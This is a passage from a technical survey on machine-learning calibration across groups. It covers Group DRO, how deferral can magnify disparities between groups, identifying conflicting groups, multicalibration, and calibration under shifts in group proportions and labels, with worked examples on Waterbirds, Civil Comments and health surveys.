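| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 0.129 | 0.070 | 0.091 |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 0.033 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Civil Comments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 0.081 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.098 |

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets but improved average calibration only on Waterbirds. The makeup of the test sets probably explains much of this difference. Half of the Waterbirds test images conflict with the cue, so better predictions on those images improve the average substantially. In CelebA's test set, blond men are about as rare as in training, so distorted probabilities on the common groups outweigh any improvement on the rare one.

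Overall ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the groups' ECEs, so the Waterbirds figure implies that the ECEs of the agreeing and conflicting halves of the images add up to at least 0.258 after ordinary training. If the classifier was nearly calibrated on the agreeing half, its ECE on the conflicting half was about 0.26 or higher.

In the tables of *Change is Hard*, the relation between ECE and worst-group accuracy depends on the dataset. On CelebA, every method with worst-group accuracy above 80% had an ECE of at least 0.058, compared with 0.033 for ordinary training. The appendix describes the two as negatively correlated and calls this a trade-off, but because a lower ECE is better, a negative correlation would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together.

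Average calibration was also a poor criterion for choosing a model. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for deciding which version of a model to keep when group labels are unavailable. Choosing the version with the lowest overall ECE gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 17.9 percentage points below the best possible choice, the largest gap of any criterion. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on the worst class gave a gap of only 2.4 points. One possible reason is that a model can have a low ECE early in training, before it has learned much, by predicting how common each class is.

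### Why deferral can widen the differences between groups

Deferral passes uncertain cases to a human to limit the harm from errors. This depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that this condition can hold on average but fail in the worst group.

They measure confidence in a two-class prediction as t = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted label. The "margin" is t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. A threshold τ defers every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of margins, accuracy on the remaining cases is

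A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

If a group's margins are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the odds that an answer with confidence t is right are exp(2μt/σ²). These odds rise with confidence when μ is positive but fall when μ is negative, so in a group with negative μ, deferring the least confident answers first removes the answers most likely to be right.

Suppose the worst group makes up 5% of cases, and its margins have a mean of −0.25 and a variance of 1. Margins in the other cases have a mean of 1.5 and the same variance. The table shows the effect of deferring every case with t below 1.

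| | Accuracy before deferral | Accuracy after deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Other cases | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| All cases | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The overall result looks like a success, but the worst group's share of the remaining errors has risen from 32% to 66%.

Calibration requires odds of exp(2t), by the definition of t, so a group with normal margins is calibrated only if μ = σ². No positive temperature can calibrate a group with a negative mean margin. With two classes, a single temperature doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so at any given deferral rate the classifier defers the same cases before and after scaling.

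Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric margin distributions, such as the normal distribution, whose cumulative distribution is log-concave to the left of the mean. For these distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and steadily reduces it if accuracy starts lower.

The tests of ordinary training used five datasets: CelebA, Waterbirds, Civil Comments, MultiNLI and a version of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. In CheXpert, the label was fluid around the lung and the cue was a support device, such as the tube doctors use to drain the fluid. The worst group was patients with fluid but no device, who may still be waiting for treatment.

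Average accuracy improved with deferral on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, where it started below 50%, and showed no consistent improvement on Waterbirds, Civil Comments or CheXpert. On MultiNLI it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of the cases, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Results were similar with a different confidence measure, based on how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

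Jones and colleagues tested whether deferral treats groups equally by comparing each classifier with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group.

Beating the reference is difficult when error rates differ widely. The first cases a classifier defers are those with margins near zero. If accuracy starts above 50% in the worst group and is higher in the rest, a classifier can match or beat the reference at every threshold only if

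f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error rate of others / error rate of worst group,

where f(0) is the density of margins at zero. With error rates of 5% and 25%, the worst group would need at least five times as high a density of cases near zero as the others.

### Deferral in toxicity classification

Surana's results for ordinary training broadly agree with this account. When the classifier answered only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments about white people, the excess over the background fell from 19.9 to 11.4 percentage points, which implies an error rate of about 12%. Deferral cut the error rate by about half for this group and by a factor of seven overall. Under Jones and colleagues' random reference, the group's error rate would have been about 4%.

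With 80% of comments answered, the excess error was lower for the other groups, at 0.8 percentage points for comments about Muslims, 1.1 for those about women and slightly below zero for those about men. Surana also says that the error rate for comments about white people stayed at 14% or more at every level of deferral, slightly above the 12% that the reported differences imply. By either figure, many of these errors have high confidence, so deferral does not remove them. Using a separate decision threshold for each identity reduced the excess error for comments about white people only from 19.9 to 19.7 points.

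The two studies had different results with Group DRO. Jones and colleagues found that Group DRO made accuracy more similar across groups, and that deferral then improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets at a rate close to the random reference. Two Civil Comments groups improved only slowly. Jones and colleagues attribute this to doubtful labels, because the curves looked normal once they removed the comments annotators disagreed on most. In Surana's experiment, the overall error rate rose as the classifier deferred more comments.

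One likely reason is that Surana's Group DRO left error rates as unequal across groups as before. Jones and colleagues expected deferral to work better with Group DRO because the groups would start with similar accuracy. Surana had reduced the rate at which group weights adapt from 0.01 to 0.001, and the background group still held 83% of the weight. Surana's groups were also harder to balance because they covered many identities, some with few examples, while Jones and colleagues used four groups on Civil Comments, defined by toxicity and any mention of Christianity.

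Unequal groups alone cannot explain why the overall error rate rose, since the background makes up 91% of the test set. The model must also have made errors on the background with high confidence. This could happen as in the earlier example with a temperature of 1, where the model is most confident about the 10% of comments it labels "toxic", and 40% of those labels are wrong. Deferring everything else would raise the error rate from 6% to 40%. Extra weight on toxic comments in training could produce such a pattern, so Surana's ECE, temperature and deferral results for Group DRO are at least compatible with each other.

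Jones and colleagues provide broader evidence than Surana, with five datasets and an explanation that fits the observed margins. Surana's result comes from one small language model on one dataset, with signs of poor tuning. It shows that a model labeled Group DRO can still be unsafe to combine with deferral, but it is weak evidence that the method generally has this effect. Developers can check whether a model is safe to combine with deferral by measuring each group's error rate at several thresholds, which requires no bins.

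A shared threshold for prediction sets can fail a group in a similar way. Octadion and colleagues point out that both failures come from applying one threshold to groups with different score distributions.

Even if deferral makes accuracy equal across groups, it can impose unequal delays or refusals. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares how often the same image-text matching model abstains in each group under different confidence scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could also use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people they prefer not to serve. It recommends reporting how well deferral performs for each group and documenting what happens to the cases a model declines.

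## Can the failing group be recognised from the input?

Lowering confidence on the conflicting group requires identifying its members without their labels. With two labels and a visible cue, a rule that did this perfectly would also solve the classification task, because the cue and the group together determine the label. A weaker rule can still help, but how much depends on what information it adds to the classifier's prediction.

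### Recognising a conflict and predicting the label

An image's background and whether the image is conflicting together determine its label. Suppose a rule correctly identifies 90% of conflicting images and 90% of agreeing ones on each background. A classifier could use this rule to predict the usual bird for the background when the rule finds no conflict, and the other bird when it does. This classifier would be right 90% of the time in all four label-cue groups, whereas the original one is right on only 36% of conflicting images. Developers with such a rule could use it to classify the birds instead of adjusting confidence.

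Comparing any classifier's prediction with the background can reveal conflicts. In the evenly split version of the 1,000-image example, the two disagree on 56 images, of which 18 (32%) are conflicting, compared with 5% of all images. But a correction based on this comparison would harm the conflicting group. It would reverse all 56 predictions, although the classifier is right on the 18 conflicting images and wrong only on the other 38. Like Platt scaling for each background, it would leave every conflicting image with the wrong label. A useful rule has to add information about the bird that the classifier's prediction leaves out.

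The equivalence is weaker when there are more labels. If a digit's colour points to the wrong one of ten digits, nine possibilities remain.

Hansen and colleagues point out that collecting the cases a classifier gets wrong produces a group on which nearly any imperfect classifier is miscalibrated. In the bird example, this group has 70 images, a confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of zero. A rule that identifies such a group may be as complex as the classifier itself, and calibration on the group may require a perfect classifier. Kim and colleagues note a similar limit for multiaccuracy. To pass every possible test, a model would have to learn the label of every input exactly, which is impossible from a small sample.

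It may also be unreasonable to demand calibration on a group that nobody could have identified in advance, as with the blurred photographs grouped by label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a rainy city whose mayor complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than sunny days in a drier city, although nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny.

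When a predictor is wrong about a group, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues blame the learning algorithm if the available data were enough to identify the group efficiently, and otherwise attribute the error to luck. By this standard, a classifier is at fault for misclassifying a waterbird in a forest if the bird is clearly visible, but not if it is too blurred to recognise.

### How much better than chance a rule must be

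An auditor can improve calibration without identifying the conflicting group exactly. Suppose a rule flags a share t of the conflicting images, and conflicting images make up a share q of the flagged images and q′ of the rest. We then set confidence to the observed accuracy in each of the two sets. If, among images of the same kind, the classifier is right equally often on flagged and unflagged ones, and its predicted labels stay the same, the remaining overconfidence on the conflicting group is

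(a₁ − a₀) × (1 − tq − (1 − t)q′),

where a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting images. Flagging at random makes both q and q′ equal to 0.05, which leaves the original gap of 0.57. The table shows three rules that do better than chance.

| Conflicting images flagged | Agreeing images flagged | Conflicting share of flagged images | Remaining overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 7% | 0.57 |
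| 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 40 of 50 | 20 of 950 | 67% | 0.28 |

The rule that flags 30 conflicting images is almost useless. The one that flags 45 catches the most conflicting images but helps less than the one that flags 40, because it also flags 95 agreeing images. Agreeing images outnumber conflicting ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false flags dilutes the correction.

A guarantee of low error requires a much better rule. Kim and colleagues consider a group that makes up a share γ of the population, and a rule that should return 1 or −1 inside the group, depending on the label, and 0 outside it. If the rule differs from these ideal values by τ on average over the whole population, a multiaccurate classifier with tolerance α has an error rate in the group of at most

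2(α + τ)/γ.

The rule in the last row of the table misses 10 conflicting images and wrongly flags 20 agreeing ones. Even if it gave the right label for the 40 it catches, τ would be 0.03. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0, the limit on the error rate is then 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, the rule could make no more than five misses and false flags combined in 1,000 images.

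### When a useful rule exists

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, but anyone who reads the questions could predict the errors.

They split the squared error of a recalibrated confidence score into three parts. Let P be the original confidence, r(P) the recalibrated one, and Y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Let Z be everything the auditor can see, including P, and m(Z) the probability that the answer is right given Z. The squared error is

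E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[Var(m(Z) | P)] + E[(r(P) − E[Y | P])²].

The term E[Var(Y | Z)] is noise that no method using these inputs could remove. The grouping loss, E[Var(m(Z) | P)], measures how much accuracy varies among cases with the same confidence. Recalibration changes only the last term, the calibration error, so an auditor can improve on recalibration only if the grouping loss is above zero.

In the bird example, the last term is zero and the squared error is 0.065. If the auditor's inputs show each bird clearly enough to identify it, there is no noise and the whole 0.065 is grouping loss. If the auditor sees only the confidence score, which is the same for every image, the grouping loss is zero and all the error counts as noise. So whether the failing group can be recognised depends on the auditor's inputs as well as on the classifier.

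Networks that rely on a cue often still encode the genuine features. When Octadion and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a ResNet-50 to balanced data, the network labelled 81% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, so the earlier layers had kept enough information to recognise most of those birds. In the face experiments of Kim and colleagues, an auditor that used the classifier's own last layer reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women to 13.6%, nearly as low as with features from a separate network. Both results concern accuracy, but they show that a flawed classifier can still contain the kind of signals an auditor needs.

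Evidence from language models is mixed. Dey and colleagues predicted whether four models with three to seven billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and science questions from ARC correctly. Adding a model's internal features to its answer probabilities clearly reduced the squared error of these predictions in only two of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.008 and 0.011. The other six comparisons were inconclusive.

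Developers also have to use the richer features at deployment. When Dey and colleagues converted the richer predictions into a non-decreasing function of the original confidence, squared error rose by 0.010 to 0.017 in five of the eight combinations.

No rule can help if the genuine features are missing from the input, as when a photograph cuts off most of the bird, or if they are too noisy to carry information. The auditor's inputs may also be too narrow. For example, an auditor given only a patient's age and sex cannot identify which chest X-rays show fluid but no drain.

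### Visible groups and proxies

Attribute groups can be recognised from the input, so developers can correct the predicted probabilities for comments that mention Muslims, for example, without first working out which ones are toxic. However, the correction may leave the harmless comments in the group with toxicity probabilities that are too high, because the mention does not distinguish them from the toxic ones.

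Sometimes the attribute is missing from the data and developers have to predict it, as with the predicted backgrounds used for prediction sets. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the damage from errors in such a proxy. If the proxy misclassifies a share e of the population and the model has a squared error of M, then

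ECE in the true group ≤ ECE in the proxy group + min(e, √(M × e)),

where both ECEs are weighted by the group's share of the population.

They tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with groups defined by race and sex. Their proxies, learned from the X-rays, misclassified membership in the group "Black women" for 2.0% of patients and in the group "white" for 9.2%. For a decision tree, the guaranteed upper bound on the worst group's weighted ECE fell from about 0.42 to 0.13 after they multicalibrated the tree on the proxy groups. Two other models started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12 and gained almost nothing from further adjustment.

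This guarantee is weak for rare groups because it weights each group's calibration error by the group's share of the images. The rule that flags 40 conflicting and 20 agreeing images misclassifies 3% of all images, so the conflicting group's weighted ECE could still be 0.03 after correction. Since the group makes up only 5% of the images, its unweighted gap could be 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, although the actual gap in the example is 0.28.

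### Groups learned from errors or outputs

Developers can also let a program form the groups. An early method for calibration, Cluster-Focal, builds them from a model's errors in training. Shui, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness*, first trained an ordinary network and computed, for each training case, the absolute difference between its confidence and its correctness (1 or 0). This value is near 1 for a confident error and near 0 for a confident right answer. They sorted the cases into four clusters by this value, then trained a second network with the focal loss

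−(1 − p)³ log p,

where p is the probability of the true label. The factor (1 − p)³ greatly reduces the loss on cases that the network already gets right with high confidence, so the network has less reason to raise its confidence further. Averaging the loss within each cluster, and then over the clusters, gives extra weight to the small cluster of confident errors.

This cluster resembles the group that Hansen and colleagues construct from a classifier's errors. Shui and colleagues can use it because the labels are known during training. The finished network doesn't assign new cases to clusters, so it doesn't have to identify a case's cluster from the input.

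On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, ECE for patients over 60 fell from 0.204 to 0.072. The table gives the ECE by age for another task, predicting whether patients with multiple sclerosis would develop new or enlarged brain lesions within two years.

| Patients | Ordinary training | Focal loss without clusters | Cluster-Focal | Focal loss with true age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
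| All | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Under 50 | 0.169 | 0.118 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| 50 and over | 0.300 | 0.188 | 0.129 | 0.165 |

Focal loss without clusters accounts for about two thirds of the improvement for older patients. The difference between the learned clusters and the true age groups is smaller than the variation between runs. The test set had only about 180 patients. On a set of that size, with ten bins and an accuracy near 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.075, and its ECE would be higher in the older group alone. The large reduction is probably real, but the remaining differences between methods may be noise.

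Calibration worsened among patients who already had active lesions, with ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.202, but improved among those without them, with ECE falling from 0.239 to 0.076. Active lesions make new ones more likely, so the network may have become underconfident on the cases that were easiest to predict.

Shui and colleagues tested groups defined by age, sex and lesions, none of which was a conflicting group. Their method also needs a first network that still makes mistakes on its training data. The Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly. If its confidence was also near 1, the differences between confidence and correctness would have been too small to form useful clusters.

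A grouping network for temperature scaling has to assign each new case to a group. Yun and colleagues designed one for classifiers that learn new classes in batches. Its inputs are the classifier's probabilities, the difference between the two largest logits, and the total probabilities of the old and the new classes. A single linear layer assigns each image to one of two groups, and each group has its own temperature. They train this layer on half of the validation data and use the other half to set the final temperatures.

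On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, average ECE was 10.18%, compared with 15.34% for the best earlier method that uses one temperature. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 15.82%, compared with 18.96%.

These gains depended on using validation images altered to imitate the older classes. When the validation images were unaltered and came only from the newest batch, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 15.96% with two learned groups and 16.13% with one temperature, a difference well within the variation between runs.

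The method works because the classifier's outputs contain signs of the problem. After learning the classes in batches, the network was more overconfident when its two largest logits were further apart, which was not true of a network trained on all the classes at once. A spurious cue may leave no such sign. In the evenly split bird example, the outputs differ only in which label gets 0.93. Accuracy is 0.93 for both predicted labels, so the best temperature for each label would be 1 and the conflicting images would stay overconfident by 0.57. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) also sort new cases into "easy" and "hard" groups in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, but they aim to improve accuracy, not calibration.

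### Why groups with different accuracy can be the wrong groups

A model may perform worse for women than for men because a misleading cue is more common in one group, so correcting it by sex may not be the right correction. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using four datasets of images or text and four training methods that use groups, including Group DRO. In one task, the label was fluid around the lung, the cue was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. They selected the training data so that the cue agreed with the label in 95% of cases for one value of the second attribute and 80% for the other. In the test data, it agreed half the time for both.

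On validation data, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers differed by 3 to 12 percentage points between the two values of the second attribute. Yet grouping by that attribute made test performance worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four. Random groups were also generally harmful. Groups based on both the cue and the label worked much better for Group DRO and for resampling, which draws equally from each group. Some groupings raised the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, by more than 0.10.

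Alloula and colleagues explain this by how closely reweighting the groups can make the training data resemble the test data. If the groups depend only on the second attribute, any weighting leaves the cue agreeing with the label in 80% to 95% of cases, and the divergence between the training and test distributions, where zero means they are identical, remains at 0.527. Weighting groups defined by cue and label reduces the divergence to 0.113, and adding the second attribute reduces it to zero. Models tended to perform better when this divergence was smaller.

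Grouping by the cause of a disparity was therefore the best way to reduce it. Averaged over Group DRO and resampling, the lower of the two accuracies for the second attribute was 0.705 after ordinary training, 0.694 when that attribute defined the groups, and 0.779 when the cue and label defined them. It was still 0.741 with up to half of the cue-label groups assigned wrongly, so the benefit did not require perfect group labels.

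The experiments did not measure calibration, but the bird example suggests what would happen. Accuracy is 0.93 in the collection with 5% conflicting images and 0.84 in the one with 20%. If the two collections were equally large, a single correction would give every image a confidence of 0.885, which is 0.525 too high for the conflicting images. Separate corrections would calibrate each collection and remove the visible disparity between them, but the conflicting images would still be overconfident by 0.57 in the first and 0.48 in the second. Correcting random groups separately would give the same correction on average, but each group would have fewer cases to fit it with.

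### What an audit without violations shows

An audit with weak rules can miss a large error. Suppose an auditor checks the 1,000 images with the rule that flags 30 conflicting and 380 agreeing ones. Accuracy on the flagged images is 0.916, which is 0.014 below the classifier's average confidence on them. This gap is within the margin of error of ±0.027, so the classifier would pass, even though it is overconfident by 0.57 on the conflicting group.

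Dividing cases into regions has a similar limit. A classifier may give a confidence of 0.7 to cases from two regions but have an accuracy of 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that the variation found between regions is a lower bound on the total grouping loss, because accuracy can still vary within each region. Accuracy may therefore vary within regions even when no variation is found between them.

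*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that groups cases into "pockets" with similar values of the features that predict the outcome. It uses one set of data to form the pockets and another to test them. The test can miss an error in a pocket with too few cases, so the audit also reports a confidence interval for each pocket's average error, which shows how large an error can be ruled out, and lists the pockets it could not test.

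They applied it to synthetic data based on a commercial algorithm for selecting patients for extra care. After converting the algorithm's score into a prediction of chronic illness, they detected no error overall. But the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.78 in a pocket with a third of the records and overestimated it in the other four. A second model, trained to predict illness directly, had no detectable error in any of these pockets, and the intervals excluded average errors larger than 0.25 conditions. Those intervals make the result much more informative than a failure to detect error alone, though opposite errors could still cancel within a pocket.

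The choice of features also limits what the audit can find. In two simulations, Modenesi and colleagues made the error depend on a feature unrelated to the outcome. They scored how well the flagged cases matched the affected ones, with 1 for a perfect match. The audit scored 0.07 and 0.43, while groups learned from the model's errors scored 0.17 and 0.75. The audit did better than groups learned from errors in most of the other simulations, so neither method is reliable for every kind of fault.

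Dey and colleagues tested the role of features directly, using two subgroups whose errors cancelled at every confidence level. A test that used features distinguishing the subgroups detected the errors, but a test that used only the confidence score did not. They also proved that passing their test does not guarantee a small remaining error.

During testing, developers who know the spurious cue can use the labels to find the images that conflict with it, then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on those images to detect the failure. They don't need a rule for recognising the group from the input alone.

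## Does calibration survive a change in group proportions?

Developers measure calibration on test data whose mix of groups may differ from the mix the classifier sees in use. For example, photos from a survey of a flooded forest might include a much larger share of waterbirds among trees than the test set did. If the classifier's behavior within each group stays the same, developers can calculate how the new mix affects its calibration.

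### The deployment gap

Let π′_g be group g's share of the new population, and let c_g and a_g be the classifier's average confidence and accuracy in that group. Then

average confidence minus accuracy in the new population = Σ_g π′_g (c_g − a_g).

In the 1,000-image example, the classifier is overconfident by 0.57 on conflicting images and underconfident by 0.03 on agreeing ones. These errors cancel when 5% of the images conflict. When 50% conflict, accuracy falls to 0.66 while confidence stays at 0.93, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.57 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.27. Confidence is the same on every image, so the ECE is also 0.27.

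The ECE could be higher if confidence varies. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration error is never smaller than the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency, so the formula gives a minimum.

Changing the group proportions changes the average gap only if the groups have different gaps. If every group's gap is zero, average confidence matches accuracy in any mix. Octadion and colleagues' per-group thresholds kept their coverage in the cue-strength sweep for the same reason. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) similarly derives that the change in average loss depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups' losses differ, and whether the high-loss groups are the ones that grow.

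### The same change after the 60-image correction

The imperfect rule from the earlier example flagged 40 of the 50 conflicting images and 20 of the 950 agreeing ones. The correction then set confidence to 0.56 on flagged images and 0.954 on the rest. Suppose the rule keeps flagging the same fraction of each group, and accuracy within a group does not depend on whether an image is flagged. The table shows the results for 1,000 new images, half of them conflicting.

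| Images | Number | Conflicting share, old mix | Conflicting share, new mix | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 411 | 67% | 97% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Not flagged | 589 | 1% | 17% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The correction halves the gap, from 0.27 to 0.13. It can't close it completely because the accuracies 0.56 and 0.954 were averages over the old mix of images in each set, and both sets now contain more conflicting images. If the rule had sorted the images perfectly, each set would have contained only one kind, and a new mix would not have changed either set's accuracy.

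### Universal adaptability

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of the label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Survey researchers face this problem when their respondents are, say, older than the population. One standard remedy, propensity score reweighting, gives each respondent a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

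which makes the sample resemble the new population. Researchers have to estimate w again for every new population.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that a single predictor can prepare for many populations at once. If P(Y | X) does not change, then

E_new[Y − f(X)] = E_old[w(X)(Y − f(X))].

The right-hand side is the error that multiaccuracy limits when the rule is w. If the auditor class contains w and f is multiaccurate with tolerance α, the average prediction in the new population is within α of the true frequency, even though f was built without data from that population. If the class contains only an approximation of w, the error is at most the sum of the error from reweighting with the approximation, α, and the average distance between the approximation and w.

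Multiaccuracy preserves only the accuracy of the average prediction. Wu and colleagues note that a predictor that is multicalibrated for a class containing the density ratio w stays calibrated in the new population. Ye and Li extend this to groups. If the predictor is multicalibrated for products of density ratios and group rules, it stays approximately multicalibrated for those groups. The extra error grows with the distance between w and the nearest ratio in the class. *HappyMap* (2023) applies the same idea to uncertainty estimates.

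Kim, Kern and colleagues tested their theorem on two American health surveys linked to death records. They used 20,050 adults from one survey to estimate the share of people in the other who died within 15 years. The first survey had twice the second's share of people aged 75 or over, and its death rate was 27.7%, compared with 17.6% in the second. The table gives the absolute error in percentage points.

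| Method | Everyone | Women | Aged 18–24 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate from the first survey | 10.10 | 8.63 | 1.57 | 4.22 |
| Propensity score reweighting | 2.37 | 2.40 | 0.00 | 3.53 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 2.43 | 6.03 | 0.51 |
| Random forest, corrected for multiaccuracy | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 2.19 |

The correction reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 demographic groups, but not among people aged 75 and over. These results are about average death rates, so they don't show whether 80% of the people with a predicted risk of 0.8 died.

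In a second experiment, the results depended heavily on the class of auditor. The researchers used 31,319 online interviews to estimate turnout in the 2014 midterm elections, and exaggerated the difference between the interviewees and the target population. An auditor based on linear regression kept the error low. One based on decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it. In Ye and Li's simulations, tree auditors did better than linear ones on nonlinear shifts. No auditor helped much when neither the model nor the auditor could use the features that defined the groups.

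The condition on the auditor class is very demanding in the bird example. When the conflicting share rises from 5% to 50%, w is 0.50/0.05 = 10 on conflicting images and 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 on agreeing ones, so any class that contains w also contains a rule that identifies conflicting images exactly. The 60-image rule can only approximate w, with a weight of 6.8 on flagged images and 0.63 on the rest. Reweighting the old test set with these weights gives an estimated accuracy of 0.79, the same as the corrected classifier's average confidence. This match is consistent with the theorem, but both estimates are wrong by 0.13.

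### When new proportions change the right answer

The theorem also requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, and a change in label-cue proportions usually alters it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x with a water background shows a waterbird are

[p(x | waterbird, water) / p(x | landbird, water)] × [share of waterbirds on water / share of landbirds on water].

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which stays the same if the images within each group stay the same. In the evenly split example, the second factor falls from 19 when the conflicting share is 5% to 1 when it is 50%.

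Suppose a blurred shape over water is four times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. The correct probability of "waterbird" is then 19/(19 + 4) = 0.83 in the old population and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 in the new one, so no single prediction for this image can be right in both. If the bird is clear enough that its appearance is a million times as common among landbirds, the probability of "waterbird" is below 0.00002 in both populations. The change is therefore a covariate shift only when the genuine features determine the label. They do not in the usual version of Colored MNIST, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

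A classifier may rely on the spurious cue even when the genuine features determine the label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a feature that determines the label completely. If P(Y | X) is unchanged, one classifier can be calibrated in both populations, but training may not find it.

Equal error rates survive a change in group proportions better than calibration does, so stable error rates are not evidence of stable calibration. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) considers networks whose internal features have the same distribution in every demographic group among cases with the same label. This property implies equal error rates, and it survives when a disease becomes more common in one group, because the patients with each label look the same as before. But the paper also shows that the property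 generally rules out calibration within each group. On a census dataset, enforcing it cut the difference in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.08 but raised the difference between the groups' average prediction errors from 0.02 to 0.15.

### Reweighting the calibration data to known proportions

Developers who know the new proportions can give each held-out case in group g the weight π′_g/π_g and refit the correction. They need group labels for the held-out data but not for new cases, and they must assume that the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

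With weights of 10 and 0.53, the bird classifier's weighted accuracy is 0.66, and the best temperature, about 3.9, lowers confidence to the same value. Average confidence now matches accuracy in the new population, but the classifier is still overconfident by 0.30 on conflicting images and underconfident by 0.30 on agreeing ones. If the proportions changed again, average confidence would no longer match accuracy.

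Reweighting works better with the 60-image rule. Weighted accuracy on the flagged images is 0.38, so the correction reverses their predicted labels and gives the reversed labels a confidence of 0.62. Accuracy on the new population rises from 0.66 to 0.76, and confidence matches accuracy on both the flagged and the unflagged images.

The weights must be set by label-cue group. In the evenly split example, half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water, both before and after the change. Weights based on only the label or only the background would therefore all equal 1 and correct nothing, even though confidence is 0.27 too high. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) likewise distinguishes changes in group proportions, which need weights by group, from changes in label frequencies, which need weights by label. It also cites evidence that widely varying weights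 can harm the training of deep networks.

Large weights make the estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which Afrin and Shihab report for their weights. For the 1,000 images it is about 190. Half of the total weight falls on only 50 conflicting images, so the weighted accuracy has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

### Estimating the new proportions without labels

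If the new proportions are unknown, the classifier's own predictions on unlabelled images can reveal them. The bird classifier's prediction disagrees with the background on 4% of agreeing images and 36% of conflicting ones. If a share π of the new images conflict, the overall rate of disagreement is

d = 0.04(1 − π) + 0.36π.

Developers who observe d = 0.20 can solve for π and get 0.50. This is the confusion-matrix method with one unknown. It requires the two rates to stay the same, and it is sensitive to errors in them. The 36% comes from 50 images and has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the measured rate had been one standard error lower, at 29%, the estimate of π would have been 0.64.

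The main alternative is expectation-maximisation (EM), which needs a classifier that gives a probability p(m | x) for every class m. It begins with the old class shares and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each case's p(m | x) by the ratio of the estimated new share of class m to its old share, and rescale the results to sum to 1.
2. Average these probabilities over all the new cases to get a new estimate of the shares.

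These methods come from research on label shift, in which label frequencies change but the inputs that go with each label stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this assumption makes no sense for weather forecasts, because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain, not the reverse. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs correcting after a label shift. The correction can work very well where the assumption holds. In the paper's simulation, estimated weights gave almost the same near-perfect calibration as the true ones. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same assumption to measure calibration in the new population from unlabelled cases.

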